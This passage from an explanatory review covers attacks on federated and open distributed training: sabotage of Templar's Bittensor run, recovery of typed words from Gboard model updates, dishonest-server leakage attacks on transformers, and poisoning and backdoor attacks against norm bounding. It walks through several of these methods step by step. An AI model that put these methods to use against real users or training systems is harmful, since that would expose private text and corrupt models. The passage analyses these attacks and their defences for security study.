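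Lidin and colleagues report that scaling "significantly reduced" the effect of faulty or malicious participants in practice, but they give no figures and do not distinguish faulty participants from malicious ones. Their published simulations cover a participant with twice the usual data and another that had fallen three rounds behind, neither of which was trying to do harm. The evidence that Gauntlet can resist a determined saboteur is therefore the arithmetic above and the fact that the run finished with benchmark results close to those of ordinary training.

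Attackers who controlled eight of the top 15 places would be a bigger problem, because they could win every vote. They would first need eight sets of hardware good enough to outperform honest participants, and according to Learn Bittensor, the standard software was not strong enough even to keep a participant registered. The guide puts training's tolerance for mistakes at about 5–7.5%, compared with up to 49% dishonest participants for Bitcoin. It gives no source for the 5–7.5% range, but one update in 15, or 6.7%, falls within it.

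### Sabotage or cheating for pay

Gauntlet mostly guards against participants who try to get paid without doing the work. Top participants could earn up to 28 TAO a day at the time of the guide. Some copied another participant's published update and submitted it as their own. Others did good work until they had a high rating, then switched off their machines, hoping to keep being paid. Lidin and colleagues describe a third trick, registering several times and uploading identical updates. To discourage it, Gauntlet squares the amount by which each participant's score exceeds the minimum before dividing up the payment. One participant who scores 10 above the minimum gets 100 shares, while ten participants who each score 1 above it get 10 shares between them.

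Copying wastes money and computing power, but it doesn't necessarily damage the model. If all 15 updates were copies of one honest update, their average would be that update, and the model would keep learning from a fifteenth of the data. People who copy also need the run to continue, since it pays them. A saboteur gives up that income, so rules that cut pay do little to deter sabotage.

The guide presents the Christmas event as sabotage, and that may be right, but somebody may instead have multiplied an update in the hope of a better score and broken the run by accident. Lidin and colleagues warn that participants may send faulty updates in good-faith attempts to earn more, and the scoring rules were only weeks old at Christmas. The 48-hour repair is consistent with both explanations, since the attacker could have kept coming back or the flaw could simply have been hard to fix. A confession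 would be better evidence of sabotage, as would a series of large updates that changed each time the developers blocked the last one.

### Whether it counts as a recorded attack

The Christmas Day event does not meet the test for a recorded attack.

| Condition | Templar at Christmas | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Named system | Subnet 3 of Bittensor | Yes |
| Date | Day reported, year inferred | Mostly |
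| In production | Live and paying, but still experimental | Doubtful |
| Hostile | Reported, with no evidence of intent | Unproven |
| Evidence others can check | One unsigned, second-hand account | No |
| Federated learning | Participants brought no data of their own | No |

Whether the run counts as production is a matter of judgement. It was live on the open internet and paid participants in tokens with real value, but the model had no known users and the developers often restarted training. TAO Times' *Alpha Tokens Pump*, which covers the week of 23 March 2025, reports that Templar's team had completed more than 200 runs. That is more than one a day since the subnet's registration, so losing a run at Christmas would not have been a disaster in itself. The only recorded damage was two days of the developers' time.

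The evidence could still improve. Participants posted the keys to their storage on the blockchain, and the storage system timestamped every upload. An investigator might be able to match a burst of enormous values to a particular account, although the account's owner would remain anonymous and could have deleted the files long ago. Covenant AI, whose team did the repair, left Bittensor in April 2026. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* covered the departure as a crisis for the whole network. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) dates the announcement to 10 April and refers to subnet 3 by a new name, Teutonic. Dare's former team is therefore a better source on the attack than whoever runs the subnet now.

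With so little in print, the attack's absence from MITRE's recent case studies is only weak evidence that MITRE overlooks attacks on distributed training.

As for the last row of the table, Templar had no private data to protect. Its participants trained on FineWebEdu, a public collection of web text, so nobody had any reason to attempt gradient inversion. The method of combining updates, on the other hand, is nearly the same. Lidin and colleagues write it as

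$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

which is federated averaging with a step size $\alpha$, a minus sign (because updates here point the opposite way) and weights that depend on rank instead of the amount of data. An oversized update would do the same harm in either system if nothing limited its size.

The attack applies to federated learning better than Gauntlet does. A validator on Templar can read every update and knows what text its sender should have used. Under secure aggregation, a federated server could not measure the loss before and after each update. Even without secure aggregation, the server could not run the check on assigned text because it does not have the clients' data. The sign step and size limits are the easiest of Gauntlet's main defences to reuse.

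### Other open training runs

Templar's later and much larger run, Covenant-72B, apparently went more smoothly. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) by participants who could come and go freely. The team kept Gauntlet but changed some details. They now scale updates relative to the median size in the group, so an attacker would need about half the group to shift it. A participant whose update improves the model more on random text than on its assigned text gets a negative score.

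In their account of the method, the communication system and the main results, they describe defences against hostile participants but report no hostile update. Covenant AI names two main problems in its progress report on the same run, validators that ran out of memory and participants that fell out of step, and neither is an attack. The company was promoting the run and had little reason to advertise sabotage, but there may also have been none to report. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are among NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre chips, and only about 20 took part. Anyone could join in principle, but few people with that much hardware would use it for vandalism.

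Node0, a training run by the company Pluralis, was open to far more people. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes how more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Snewin assumes that an open system will attract malicious participants, and gives the example of a machine that sends random gradients because they take less computation to produce than real ones. Node0 had limited protection against this. It checked that participants were running the right code, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification, and it clipped unusually large gradients to keep training stable. Pluralis planned to add a method of combining updates that tolerates malicious participants, but had not yet done so.

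Two other well-known runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, accepted only approved participants, so they provide little evidence of what strangers would do. Bittensor's subnet 38, which was training a 1-billion-parameter model in December 2024, let strangers join and paid them. Its records still need checking for hostile updates.

Snewin's account of Node0's network and its failures describes no attack either, but an attack there could have been hard to recognise. Machines dropped out all the time, and some managed to average their work with only 10% of their peers, so a saboteur who spoiled a few rounds might have looked much like a participant with a bad internet connection.

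## Recovering typed words from Google keyboard updates

Unlike Templar, Google's Gboard keyboard learns from private text, including people's messages and searches. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that an attacker who obtained a single phone's update to Gboard's next-word model could list the typed words that produced it with high accuracy and sometimes rebuild whole sentences.

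Suliman and Leith extracted the working model from the Gboard app, with its production design and trained values, but simulated the rest of the experiment. They used messages from a research collection, computed the updates themselves, and intercepted nobody's data. The searches of incident registers and news, up to 6 December 2026, found no report of anyone using the method against a real Gboard user.

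### How a typed word shows up in the update

The model had a dictionary of 9,502 words. At each point in a sentence, it scored every word and converted the scores into probabilities for the next word. Each word's score included a bias, a constant specific to that word. Training raised the bias of the word that actually came next and lowered the biases of the others, because this would have improved the prediction.

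Suppose the dictionary had only four words, the user typed "soon", and the learning rate (which sets the size of a training step) was 0.001:

| Word | Probability before training | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| soon | 0.2 | +0.0008 |
| later | 0.5 | −0.0005 |
| there | 0.2 | −0.0002 |
| tomorrow | 0.1 | −0.0001 |

Only the bias of "soon" went up. The attacker subtracts the old biases from the new ones and lists every word whose bias rose. This doesn't require the repeated guessing used to reconstruct images.

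For a longer text, the change in the bias of word $k$ after one training step is

$$\Delta b_k = \eta\left(n_k - \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n_k$ is the number of times the user typed the word, $T$ is the number of words in the text, and $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the model gave the word at position $t$. If the user never typed a word, $n_k$ is zero and the bias can only fall. If the user did type it, the bias rises unless the model expected the word more often than it appeared.

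Suliman and Leith tried this on the sentence "learning online is not so private". Exactly six biases stood out, and they belonged to the right six words. Each had moved by between 0.000994 and 0.000998, almost the full 0.001, which means that the model had considered all six unlikely. (Their table prints the values as negative. That is the sign of the gradient, while the biases themselves rise. The attack works the same way under either convention.)

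The attack is most likely to miss very common words. If someone typed "the" only once in 1,000 words and the model gave it an average probability of 3%, the sum in the formula would be 30 and the bias would fall.

### Putting the words in order

The list of words has no order, but the updated model can supply one, because it has just trained on the user's sentences. Suliman and Leith recovered the order as follows:

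1. They gave the updated model one recovered word as the start of a sentence and looked at its predictions for the next word.
2. They discarded every prediction that was not on the recovered list, added the likeliest remaining word, and continued until the sentence was complete.
3. They repeated this from each recovered word, which produced many more sentences than the user had typed.
4. They measured how surprising each candidate was to the old model and to the updated one, and kept those with the largest percentage fall.

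A sentence's surprise is the sum of the negative logarithms of its word probabilities. A sentence whose surprise fell from 12 to 3 would score 75%. The researchers kept as many candidates as the user had sentences. A server would know roughly how many that was, because federated averaging weights each update by the amount of data behind it.

The reconstructions improved the longer the simulated phone trained. Suliman and Leith show results for 50, 100 and 1,000 passes over the same messages, by which point the model has partly memorised them. Real phones train much less. In the procedure that Xu, Zhang and colleagues published in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), a phone goes through its data once per round. Suliman and Leith partly compensated for this by multiplying the difference between the old and updated models to imitate a larger training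 step. After a single pass, this produced good sentences only some of the time, so the word list is the more robust result.

### Settings and recovery rates

The text came from a collection of American English text messages. Each simulated user had between 16 and 256 sentences of four words, about the average sentence length in Gboard's training data. Even 256 sentences is well below the average of 400 four-word sentences per update that Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) cite in *Decepticons* for an early Gboard deployment.

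Suliman and Leith scored word recovery with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of recovered words that the user typed with the share of typed words that were recovered. They plot the scores and describe them as high in almost every condition, but give no overall rate. The maximum score is below 1 because the model replaces every word outside its dictionary with the same "unknown" marker.

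| Condition | Range tested | Effect on word recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per user | 16 to 256 | Little |
| Passes over the data | 1 to 1,000 | Little |
| Mini-batches | 32 sentences, or 16 for the smallest users | Little |
| Noise at every training step | Up to 0.1, before multiplying by the learning rate | Little, once the attacker drops small rises |
| Noise added once at the end, after one pass | Up to 0.0001 | Little |
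| Noise added once at the end, after many passes | 0.01 or more | Recovery falls drastically |

The researchers report that the closest earlier attack on text generally recovered no more than half of the words. When they tried the standard method for recovering images on the sentence "how are you", it produced "how are venue" after 1,000 iterations.

A phone divides its data into small groups, called mini-batches, and takes one training step after each. This gives little protection because the steps add up. Each step raises the biases of the words in its batch by nearly the full amount, and the other steps usually lower them by much less.

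Noise hinders the attack more at first, because it raises the biases of some untyped words by chance. In one test with 256 sentences, the attack listed about 600 words, and the user had typed only about 300 of them. But the biases of the typed words rose more, so the attacker could set a threshold and discard the untyped words.

The size of the noise relative to the signal explains why some noise hides typed words and some doesn't. A typed word changes its bias by about 0.001 in one training step. Noise of 0.1 added during training is multiplied by the learning rate, which shrinks it to 0.0001, a tenth of that change. Noise of 0.01 added at the end is ten times as large as the change. Suliman and Leith found that noise of 0.1 added at the end ruined the reconstructed sentences, but it also ruined the model.

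The dictionary also gives users some accidental protection, since unusual names and slang come out as "unknown" in the recovered text. Suliman and Leith point out that even an unordered list of words can be sensitive, because somebody could search it for keywords.

### What an attacker would need

The attacker needs the global model from before training and one phone's update. The model is easy to get because Google sends it to phones, but getting the update is much harder.

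Someone who controls the phone could read the update, but could also read the typing directly. Someone who taps the network would have to break the encryption. That leaves the server, where an insider, an intruder or Google itself might copy updates before the system combines them. Copying alone would leave no trace in the global model.

In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, all at Google, describe several barriers to recovering typed words from updates. A team separate from Gboard runs the server, which combines updates immediately and does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them. Changes to the server's software go through code review, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An insider would have to defeat these controls, but they would not stop Google if the company decided to change them.

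Recovered words are also more harmful if the attacker knows who typed them. In 2023, for *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, Suliman, Leith and Halimi modified a Pixel 4a so that they could read its traffic. Gboard's requests to the training server included security data with randomly generated folder names, which could identify the phone. Separate log messages contained the phone's Android ID with the time and number of a training run. Zhang and colleagues write that the token a phone uses to prove it is genuine contains no device identifiers, and that the server discards the token before combining updates. The two accounts conflict on what the phone sends, and outsiders could not check at the time what Google did with the data afterwards.

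### Which Gboard models had which protection

Google's two main protections, differential privacy and secure aggregation, guard against different people. Differential privacy limits what somebody can learn from the finished model. In Gboard, phones clip their own updates, but the server adds the noise only after combining them, so whoever controls the server could read a single update before then. Clipping doesn't help much because it scales the whole update by one number, so every increase is still an increase. Secure aggregation would hide a single update from the server.

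Differential privacy came first and spread much further. According to Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the Spanish next-word model was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a published formal privacy guarantee. Xu and Zhang report on the state of deployment two years later in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). They describe the replacement of the last older models in *Synthetic and federated* (2025).

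| Date | Gboard models | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Spanish in Spain | Clipping and noise, with only a weak guarantee | No |
| February 2022 | Next-word model for Spanish in Spain | Epsilon of 8.9 | No |
| By June 2023 | A small English model that triggers corrections | Not stated | Yes |
| Mid-2023 | More than 20 language models | Yes | US English and Spanish in Spain only |
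| February 2024 | More than 30 language models | Epsilon from 0.994 to 13.69 | The same two |
| July 2025 | All production language models trained on user data | Yes | Not stated; Google describes a "trusted server" |

Google treats an epsilon of 10 as reasonable and 1 as strong. It reached an epsilon of 0.994 for Brazilian Portuguese by including more than 12,000 phones in every round and letting each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

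Suliman and Leith wrote in 2022 that Gboard did not use secure aggregation. By the following summer two of its language models did, but most still did not in February 2024. Xu and colleagues explain that secure aggregation made training notably slower and was harder to run with the large rounds needed for strong differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues add that Google prioritized differential privacy because many more people can access a finished model than can access the server. That priority is sensible, but it left most models relying on access controls against the attack that Suliman and Leith describe.

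There is some evidence that secure aggregation would not completely stop word recovery. Suliman, Leith and Halimi ran the attack on the sum of many simulated users' updates. When the model had biases in its final layer, combining more users' updates gave no visible protection. When they removed the biases, the attack became less effective as they combined more updates.

Recovering words this way is less alarming than it sounds, because a standard Gboard round combines updates from at least 6,500 phones. If each phone contributes 400 four-word sentences, the round covers more than 10 million words, and a list of the ones that appeared would include most of a 9,502-word dictionary. The list would not show who typed what. Secure aggregation therefore protects individuals if the server follows the rules and the other phones in the round are real.

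### The case that practical systems are safe

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the most thorough case for the safety of practical systems in *SoK*, which they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They tested image-reconstruction attacks by a server that observes updates but does not interfere. They varied how the client trained, which model it used, and what it did to the update before sending it.

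Their main measure scores how different two images look, and they treat a reconstruction as unrecognisable once the score passes 0.1. The table shows how the results changed as the client took more training steps before sending its update. The images were tiny, 32 by 32 pixels, and came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The "generator" attack uses a second model, trained on similar pictures, to produce plausible guesses.

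| Data and attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images from CIFAR-10, direct | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 images from CIFAR-10, generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| 8 images from CIFAR-100, direct | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 images from CIFAR-100, generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

All four attacks had failed by the fourth step, and a client with thousands of images would take far more steps. When the client trained in mini-batches, the attacks failed after roughly three to six batches, even if the attacker knew the batch size.

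Large batches were another obstacle. The direct attack recovered 67% of the images in a batch of 5, 4% in a batch of 20, and none in a batch of 50. Higher resolution also made the attack less effective, and even fairly good reconstructions lost the details that matter for privacy. For example, a reconstructed clock was recognisable but showed the wrong time.

The attacks also worked only early in training. For one of the nine models that Du and colleagues followed over 100 rounds, the reconstructions stopped revealing anything after about round 15. Clients could also defeat the attacks by rounding the numbers in their updates very coarsely, which in one test reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5%.

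These results are convincing for images, with some exceptions. Du and colleagues count a defence as acceptable even if it reduces accuracy by up to 30%, which few companies would tolerate. An attack designed for altered updates still produced recognisable images from CIFAR-100 after clipping, with scores of about 0.05. With 100 images in a batch, the generator attack still had a nearly 9% chance of recovering the most exposed one. That makes it unreliable against a particular person, but it could still be useful to somebody with access to a million updates.

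The bigger problem is that the results may not apply to a keyboard. Du and colleagues discuss text but do not test it, and their list of known attacks leaves out Suliman and Leith's. An image attack has to find a picture whose gradient matches the update, and every extra training step makes the update harder to match. The keyboard attack depends only on whether each bias went up, and extra steps mostly push a typed word's bias further in the same direction.

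Suliman and Leith's attack relies on the model giving low probabilities to words that do not come next, as a well-trained keyboard model does. Several local steps, mini-batches and a well-trained model all defeat image reconstruction, but they give a keyboard user little protection against word recovery.

### A server that alters the model

A dishonest server can recover much more than one that only observes updates, because it can alter the model that phones train. Fowl and colleagues showed how to carry out such an attack on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Their method changes only parameter values, so a phone that checked only the model's structure would not detect the attack.

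A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers that also encodes its position in the sentence. Fowl and colleagues set up part of the model so that every row of a layer takes the same measurement of each word but has a different threshold. If one row responds to words that measure above 3 and the next to words above 4, subtracting the second row's update from the first's leaves only the words between 3 and 4. If only one word falls in that range, the attacker recovers its numbers almost exactly and can match them to a dictionary entry and a position.

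The server also alters the attention mechanism, through which words in a sentence influence one another, so that every word carries part of its sentence's first word as a label. The attacker can then sort the recovered words by label to keep different people's sentences apart, even if the update combines many users.

Fowl and colleagues tested this on encyclopedia articles, treating each article as a separate user, with three models of 11 million to 124 million parameters. With the largest model, they recovered over 90% of the tokens in a single text of more than 1,000 tokens and put them in the correct position. When they combined updates from more than 100 users, each with 32 tokens, they recovered almost all of the tokens and put more than half in the correct position. The accuracy of an earlier attack, in which the server only observed, fell below 20% almost immediately as texts got longer,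 then approached zero.

The Gboard model that Suliman and Leith extracted was not a transformer, so these figures do not apply to it directly. Each simulated user also took only one training step, although Fowl and colleagues argue that a dishonest server could create equivalent conditions by choosing the phones' learning rate.

The operator could also cheat more simply by filling a round of 6,500 phones with 6,499 fakes told to send zeros. The sum that secure aggregation reveals would then be the one real person's update. Suliman, Leith and Halimi note that the operator usually also runs the system that certifies which phones are genuine. Zhang and colleagues at Google acknowledge that secure aggregation's guarantee depends on a server that follows the protocol. They also describe adding noise on each phone, which would give some protection even against a malicious server. Xu and colleagues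 instead added noise centrally for their two models with secure aggregation.

### Whether phones could catch a dishonest server

Du and colleagues consider dishonest servers unrealistic because phones could easily detect the altered models. *Hear No Evil* (2025) supports this view with a lightweight statistical check that a phone could run on a model before training. It concludes that such checks keep these attacks from being a serious threat to practical systems.

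Fowl and colleagues disagree because they expect attackers to adapt, for example by adding a little noise to hide the repeated measurements, so defenders would always be catching up. A dishonest server could also send the altered model to a few phones for one round and then go back to the normal model, and later rounds would soon overwrite the altered one. A check protects people only if their phones run it. Google writes both Gboard and the server's software, so if Google were the attacker, it could leave the check out.

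Suliman, Leith and Halimi give the best reply to the view that practical systems are safe, arguing that the safety comes mostly from trusting the operator. Users have to trust that the server follows the protocol, that nobody designed the model to leak data, that the certificates are genuine, that the other phones are real, and that the software cannot bypass aggregation. Anyone who trusts a company that far, they argue, could almost as well send it the raw data and trust it to delete the data after training.

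Their study of Gboard gives two examples. Before a training round, the server could have a phone run a preliminary calculation and return the result without aggregation. The server could also assign phones to training groups using requests that identified the device and its user. Both features have legitimate uses, and the researchers found no evidence that Google had abused them. They also accept that trust in a reputable, well-supervised operator may be justified, and that complete protection against a malicious one is probably impossible.

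Google has responded by making the server's behaviour checkable. It uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that run only approved software and hide their contents even from the machine's owner. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes early experiments with using them to find new words for Gboard's dictionaries. InfoQ (2025) reported that by March 2025 Google was using the system for this purpose in more than 900 languages. In this use, the system counted words rather than training the next-word model.

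*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that also trains Gboard models inside this protected hardware. Outsiders can verify its differential privacy for the first time, and its models train faster and are more accurate with smaller privacy budgets than before.

This is the most important change since Suliman and Leith's experiment. If the hardware works as intended, an insider at Google can no longer copy updates just by changing the server's code, because phones can refuse to send data to software that does not match the published version. The new system may not use the kind of updates that Suliman and Leith attacked. Daly and colleagues write that the server processes "collected data" on a schedule that does not depend on which phones are available, which suggests that phones may now upload encrypted examples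 for the server to train on.

Users still have to trust someone. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says the related word-finding system's guarantees depend on the protected hardware in processors from AMD, Intel and others working correctly. Someone outside Google also has to read the published software, since a hidden flaw in it would affect every phone that relied on it.

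## Poisoning a model trained on phones

The phones that train a keyboard model could also be used to attack it by sending corrupted updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them at Google, made the most direct attempt to measure the damage this would do under production conditions. In a 2022 security conference paper, they concluded that federated learning is "highly robust" in practice, even with simple defences that use few resources.

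That is mostly right for untargeted poisoning, provided the server limits the size of each update. Without a limit, the paper's own results show more damage than the phrase suggests, and a system as large as Gboard would probably do worse still. Several kinds of backdoor work despite a size limit, at least when the attacker controls a large share of the clients.

### Two realistic attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues started with eight possible types of attacker, which differ in whether they alter updates or only data, whether they can see the model in training, and whether they attack once or keep adapting. The researchers ruled out six. For example, an attacker who has broken into phones and can see the model has no reason to corrupt only data, because altering updates does more harm. They also ruled out attackers who keep adapting but cannot see the model, because these would have nothing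 to adapt to.

One of the two remaining attackers corrupts the data on some phones and never sees the model in training. Studying the app's predictions would not help, because they come from a separate copy of the model. In the experiments, this attacker kept the images and gave them wrong labels. One method swapped labels in a fixed pattern. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 0 became class 9, class 1 became class 8, and so on. The other method trained a stand-in model and gave each image the label to which the stand-in assigned the lowest probability. On a keyboard, the equivalent would presumably be typing misleading text.

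The other attacker breaks into phones and writes the updates directly. This attacker receives the current global model whenever the server picks one of those phones, and can adapt from round to round. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this by training the model to increase its errors. They then rescaled the resulting update to do as much harm as possible while still getting past the server's defence.

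For an app with one billion installations, their ceiling of 0.1% of clients for corrupted data is 1 million phones, and their ceiling of 0.01% for altered updates is 100,000 phones.

### Results with plain averaging

Plain averaging has no protection against poisoning, but according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, it was the only method real applications used at the time to combine updates. They tested it on three simulated tasks: recognising handwritten letters and digits (FEMNIST), sorting small photos into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and sorting shoppers into 100 classes by what they bought (Purchase).

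| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Accuracy with no attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The ten-point loss on FEMNIST is hard to square with "highly robust", especially since 0.01% of 34,000 clients is only about three.

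The FEMNIST figures also conflict within the paper. The table uses the introduction's figures. The detailed results start from 82.3% and reverse the order, with a loss of about 2 points for altered updates and about 5 for corrupted data. The introduction's figures fit better with the Purchase task, where altered updates also did far more harm than corrupted data.

Either version probably understates the damage from altered updates, because the researchers scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies the update by an enormous constant. A single such update can wreck the model, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model learns nothing further after that. A model wrecked in round 200 would still be scored on the best accuracy it had reached by round 199. So 73.4% seems to be roughly the accuracy an operator could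 recover by noticing the collapse and restoring the best earlier copy.

Very few hostile updates were needed. The FEMNIST run combined 50 updates in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 in total, and 0.01% of those is 2.5. The figure for CIFAR-10 is also 2.5, and for Purchase it is 1.25. (For those two tasks, 0.01% of the clients is less than one client. The simulation presumably produced hostile updates at the right average rate instead of fixing a group of hostile clients.)

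Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the server picking so few clients that most rounds contain no hostile one. With 50 clients per round and a hostile share of 0.01%, only 1 round in 200 contains a hostile client. But a standard Gboard round combines at least 6,500 phones. At the same hostile share, 48% of rounds would contain at least one hostile phone, and a model that relied on plain averaging would be unlikely to last more than a few rounds.

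The researchers acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack, and that production rounds can include up to 5,000 clients, though their main phone experiments used 25 or 50. The protection they found in random selection therefore depends on small rounds, which the largest real systems do not use.

### How norm bounding limits the damage

Norm bounding makes it pointless to send an enormous update. An update's overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the server applies the limit like this:

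$$\Delta' = \Delta \times \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is its size, $\tau$ is the limit and $\Delta'$ is the update that goes into the average.

For example, a server might train a two-parameter model with 50 equally weighted clients and limit each update to a size of 0.5. Each of the 49 honest clients sends (−0.3, +0.4), which has a size of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and so passes unchanged. The attacker sends (+30, −40), which has a size of 50. The server multiplies it by 0.5/50 = 0.01 and gets (+0.3, −0.4).

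| | Change in first parameter | Change in second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 honest clients | −0.300 | +0.400 |
| One attacker, no limit | +0.306 | −0.408 |
| One attacker, limit of 0.5 | −0.288 | +0.384 |

One hostile client in 50 can reverse the whole round without the server's size limit, but with the limit in place the model still moves in the right direction at 96% of its normal speed. The limit also removes the problem with large rounds, because if 0.01% of clients are hostile, they can supply only about 0.01% of the total size that the server permits.

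The limit works only if clients cannot choose their own weight. Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data, and a hostile client could lie about how much it has. In the three-client example of a training round, client A held 100 of the 1,000 examples. If it had claimed 10,000, its weight would have risen from 10% to 92%. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, gives every update equal weight.

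Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, with norm bounding in place, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. They think an attacker could realistically alter updates from only 0.01% of clients. Two more elaborate methods, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, did about as well. Multi-Krum keeps only the updates that lie close to many others, and trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging.

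Norm bounding takes much less computation than Multi-Krum because it measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. For a round of 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum makes about 12.5 million comparisons, each involving every parameter in the model. When there was no attack, norm bounding did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the original version of Krum reduced it from 86.6% to 46.9%.

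A patient attacker can still do some harm, because each hostile update can move the model by up to the limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran one test for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending altered updates. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, but accuracy with norm bounding fell by up to 5 points.

Corrupted data is even easier to contain. In the FEMNIST test, each hostile client trained on 20,000 mislabelled images, while an honest client had about 20. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard 100 times the average as a practical maximum, since phones can process only limited data in a round. Under that limit, corrupted data had a negligible effect even when 10% of clients used it.

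Phones running Gboard already clip their updates for differential privacy, but an attacker who controls a phone's software could skip that step. Clipping therefore stops such an attacker only if the server also enforces it, which secure aggregation makes harder.

### Stronger attackers

None of these experiments ran on a production system. The data in real federated systems is private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used public images and shopping records. None of their tasks involved language. Somebody could also invent a better attack than the ones they tried.

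*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes a poisoning attack that uses only genuine data with correct labels. The hostile clients keep choosing the examples that are hardest for the model. Training on these still goes well, so the clients' updates look normal, but the global model gradually gets worse at everything else. The paper reports an accuracy drop of 8.98% against FLTrust, a strong defence in which the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point the same way as its own.

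This is good evidence that checking for abnormal updates is not enough. It is much weaker evidence of a danger to Gboard, because Liu and colleagues let the attacker control up to 10% of clients. Their attack also requires control over how the phone trains, and Shejwalkar and colleagues put the upper limit for that kind of access at 0.01% of clients, a thousand times lower.

A benchmark called FLPoison has the same limitation. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. Every client took part in every round, and in one of the two main set-ups 4 of the 20 clients were hostile. These conditions are very different from those of a phone keyboard, but the results show how norm bounding performs against a strong attacker. The table averages the results over all the attacks of each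 type.

| | Plain averaging | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits under untargeted poisoning | 62.4% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy on photos under untargeted poisoning | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| Success of targeted attacks on digits | 76.7% | 75.6% |
| Success of targeted attacks on photos | 57.9% | 54.5% |

Without an attack, the models averaged about 95% accuracy on digits and 71% on photos across the defences. Norm bounding therefore recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to untargeted poisoning. It made almost no difference to the targeted attacks, most of which were backdoors.

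### Which backdoors survive

Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments because they considered untargeted poisoning especially relevant to production systems. But they acknowledge in an appendix that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor in a system with advanced defences, even though similar mislabelling has no effect as an untargeted attack. A backdoor only has to change the model's answers on a few inputs, and honest clients rarely have examples that would correct those answers.

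The 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tested how well backdoors work under more practical conditions. They simulated 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were hostile, and the server picked 10 at random each round. The clients had different mixes of data, some were slow and some lost their connection. The server used plain averaging with no defence. The researchers also ran an idealised version with evenly mixed data and reliable devices for comparison.

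They tested six attacks, and four of them matter most for the results:

- In an edge-case attack, hostile clients mislabel rare inputs that honest clients hardly ever see.
- In a distributed attack, each hostile client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the backdoor responds to the pieces together.
- In model replacement, one client scales up its update so that the average comes out close to the attacker's own model. (Chen and colleagues consider this scaling impractical because it damages ordinary accuracy.)
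- Neurotoxin changes mainly the parameters that honest updates rarely touch.

Several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets under idealised conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the data. On hospital records, the edge-case attack worked at every share of hostile clients tested, while the other three attacks did much worse. On shopping records, the distributed attack succeeded at one share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would surely notice. Several attacks still did well on photos, film reviews and news articles. Adding hostile clients did not reliably make the attacks more successful.

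Chen and colleagues also measured how much each attack's success varied over the last tenth of training. Some attacks with high average success varied a lot from round to round, particularly on images and on the hospital and shopping records. Reporting only the final round could make such an attack look dependable.

The simulation may overstate the risk to phones in one way and understate it in another. Its hostile share was high, since 1% to 10% of a billion phones is 10 million to 100 million. But its small rounds may have made the attacks look less stable than they would be at scale. With 10 clients per round and 1% of them hostile, about nine rounds in ten contain no hostile client, and the backdoor can fade between the rounds that do. At the same 1% share, every round of 6,500 phones would contain about 65 hostile ones.

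This also weakens the argument that random selection keeps attackers from taking part regularly. Random selection does keep any particular phone from taking part regularly, but if an attacker controlled 0.1% of the phones, a round of 6,500 would include six or seven of them on average, and fewer than 1 round in 600 would include none.

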